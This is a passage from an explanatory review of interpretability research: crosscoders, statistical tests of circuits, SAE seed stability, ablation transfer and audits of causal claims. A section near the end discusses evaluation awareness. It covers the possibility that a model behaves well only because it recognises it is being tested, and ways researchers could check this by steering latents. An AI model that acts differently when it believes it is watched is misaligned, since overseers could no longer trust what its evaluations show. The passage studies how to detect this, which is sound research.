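Minder and colleagues also tested the labels causally. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and used KL divergence to measure how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. On the first nine response tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific lengths closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, the half that appeared most chat-specific did no better than the rest. When they ranked those same latents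 by their new ratios, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK.

Both crosscoders, using all their latents, closed 78 percent of the gap on these early tokens and 59 percent over whole responses. The original crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK version, and its error was in which latents were labelled as carrying that difference. The chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK version include some that represent false statements by the user and several that represent different reasons to refuse a request.

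Even these latents leave much unexplained. Over whole responses, inserting the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than inserting the latents. Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers between user and model turns worked at least as well as inserting the most chat-specific half of the latents. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

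### Formal tests of six circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the model's performance. The circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts, which they set at between 40 and 60 percent.
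- **Independence** tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality** tests for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. Removing a real member of the circuit should matter more than removing at least 90 percent of these additions.

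The tests covered two circuits from compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The greater-than circuit makes GPT-2 small choose a later year when completing a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
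|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations, so the induction circuit's two passes are weaker evidence than the failures.

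The tests can also fail to measure the properties they are meant to check. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher or lower than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The independence test has a similar problem. If removing the circuit left the model with the same high score on every prompt, the scores would be independent even though the behaviour had survived.

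In more lenient tests, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so they were clearly not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

Their removal results were harder to interpret. When they took replacement values from similar prompts, knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

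### SAEs trained from different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE trained with a different seed should find the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and other early work on GPT-2 found that two SAEs shared more than 90 percent of their latents.

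Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less overlap in larger dictionaries. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

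SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unshared latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, on average about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The earlier results may still be correct for the smaller, L1-penalised SAEs they came from. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller SAEs and in those with an L1 penalty, and less in top-k SAEs. Google DeepMind told them that every GemmaScope SAE started from the same seed, so matches between GemmaScope SAEs from neighbouring layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

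Many of the unmatched latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Failing to find a concept in one SAE is therefore little evidence that the model lacks it.

The two SAEs could have captured the same information despite their low overlap. Suppose a model represents some property as a point in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct every point exactly, but the highest similarity between a latent and its counterpart is 0.5, so no latent counts as shared.

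*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found this pattern in real SAEs. Individual latents varied between seeds, but the low-dimensional spaces they spanned recurred. Latents that reappeared in other SAEs carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones individually had little effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms. Changing the seed is therefore a bigger problem for claims about individual latents, especially rare ones, than for claims about what a whole dictionary captures.

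### Repeating an ablation in a second SAE

Two latents can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs, so removing them may have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that encode images. He ablated a latent in one SAE and, separately, its match in an SAE with a different seed, and recorded the change that each ablation caused in the network's output. Writing these changes as δ₁ and δ₂, he calculated

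$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_2-\delta_1\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2}$$

over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first.

Across three settings with 2,560 pairs each, the pass rate ranged from 12 to 70 percent. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Some ablations therefore carry over, though in the worst setting most did not.

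Much of the outcome can be predicted without running the later layers. The same error, computed where the edit takes place, equals

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the latents' activation values across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li used this formula to predict which pairs would pass, and was wrong for at most 1.3 percent of them.

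At the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can reach an error of 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents that barely meet Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 cannot pass at this layer, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Paulo and Belrose's 30 to 42 percent therefore does not estimate how many ablations would carry over. Li's percentages come from image models, so they do not estimate this for language models either.

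### Different circuits for the same task

Circuit searches have a similar problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". The researchers split the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occur in the training data, then searched for circuits in each band and in a mixed sample. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

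Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences reflected the search more than any specialisation in the models, so they do not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and the connections common to most bands reproduced at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches in the same band returned different circuits.

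Whether researchers can detect several faithful circuits depends on how they run them. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the search selects two of these connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those two, whereas source-level evaluation keeps all 50. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. It also makes circuits identical if they differ only in which connections they use from the same heads, so several faithful circuits may look like one.

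As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same pipeline detected the difference, so the negative result for frequency bands is not simply a failure of the method. The negative result does not cover specialisation in particular token positions.

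The title still claims slightly more than the transfer tests show. The tests show that the circuits are interchangeable, but redundant pathways would be too, as in an OR gate. The better evidence for a single mechanism is that the researchers could swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the task.

### Evaluation awareness in a system card

AI developers publish system cards to document a model's abilities and risks, and some now include evidence from SAE latents. The assessment behind Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and that latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also became more active. They then steered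 the model along these latents.

If suppressing such latents makes a model behave worse, it may have behaved well before because it recognised the test. Alternatively, any edit of this strength might disrupt its behaviour, which researchers could check by suppressing matched random latents. Even if the random latents have much less effect, a latent labelled "AI safety" may represent safety itself as well as the suspicion of a test, so suppressing it could directly make the model less careful. To separate this explanation from the first, researchers could suppress the latents in situations where safety matters but the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If its behaviour still deteriorates there, the latents do more than signal evaluations.

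In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) asks whether the evidence on misaligned behaviour in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reflects something that functions like an emotion or only the kind of situation the model is in. The card draws on both SAE latents and directions that represent emotions, but it does not report results from both together for the episodes most relevant to alignment, which makes the two readings harder to tell apart.

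### Two reviews of the literature

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that these problems extend beyond a few papers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu looked for stated identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result would single out the claimed mechanism. One such assumption for a patching experiment is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and one for an SAE is that the dictionary recovers the features the model uses.

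They chose ten prominent papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, and one person coded all ten.

| Finding | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Separate section on identification assumptions | 0 |
| Partial discussion of them | 6 |
| No explicit statement of them | 4 |
| Full test that could have refuted the causal claim | 0 |
| Partial sensitivity analysis | 3 |
| Score such as faithfulness presented as causal support, without separate assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part |

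In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again recorded no separate section in any of them. However, they worked from the title, abstract and publication details, which would not normally show whether the main text had such a section. They also agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 percent of cases, when about 42 percent would be expected by chance. The count for the original ten papers is better evidence because it rests on searches of the main text, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and do not treat the figures as estimates for the whole field.

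They propose that papers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed, so that later researchers know what to test. For example, they cite experiments in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, which challenges the assumption that an SAE recovers a fixed set of features.

In a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask what evidence different claims need. They grade evidence according to the claim it is used to support, so the same experiment can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

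| Claim about a latent | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its description is correct | Selected texts on which it is active | Difficult counterexamples that separate it from similar latents |
| It predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Tests on new kinds of data, against baselines with the same supervision |
| It plays a role in the mechanism | Activity that accompanies the behaviour | Controlled edits that also test alternative pathways |
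| It can control the model | A few successful examples | Comparison with other control methods, including side effects |

By this standard, a difference in activation between reasoning text and ordinary text is weak evidence that a latent takes part in reasoning. Judging whether a latent is useful also requires comparing it with other methods. In one benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, steering with a direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

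The survey found a similar dependence in text classification. Some studies reported that classifiers built on SAE latents beat classifiers built on ordinary activations, but these studies took the ordinary activations only from the last token. When other researchers let the ordinary classifier combine information from all tokens, much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared.
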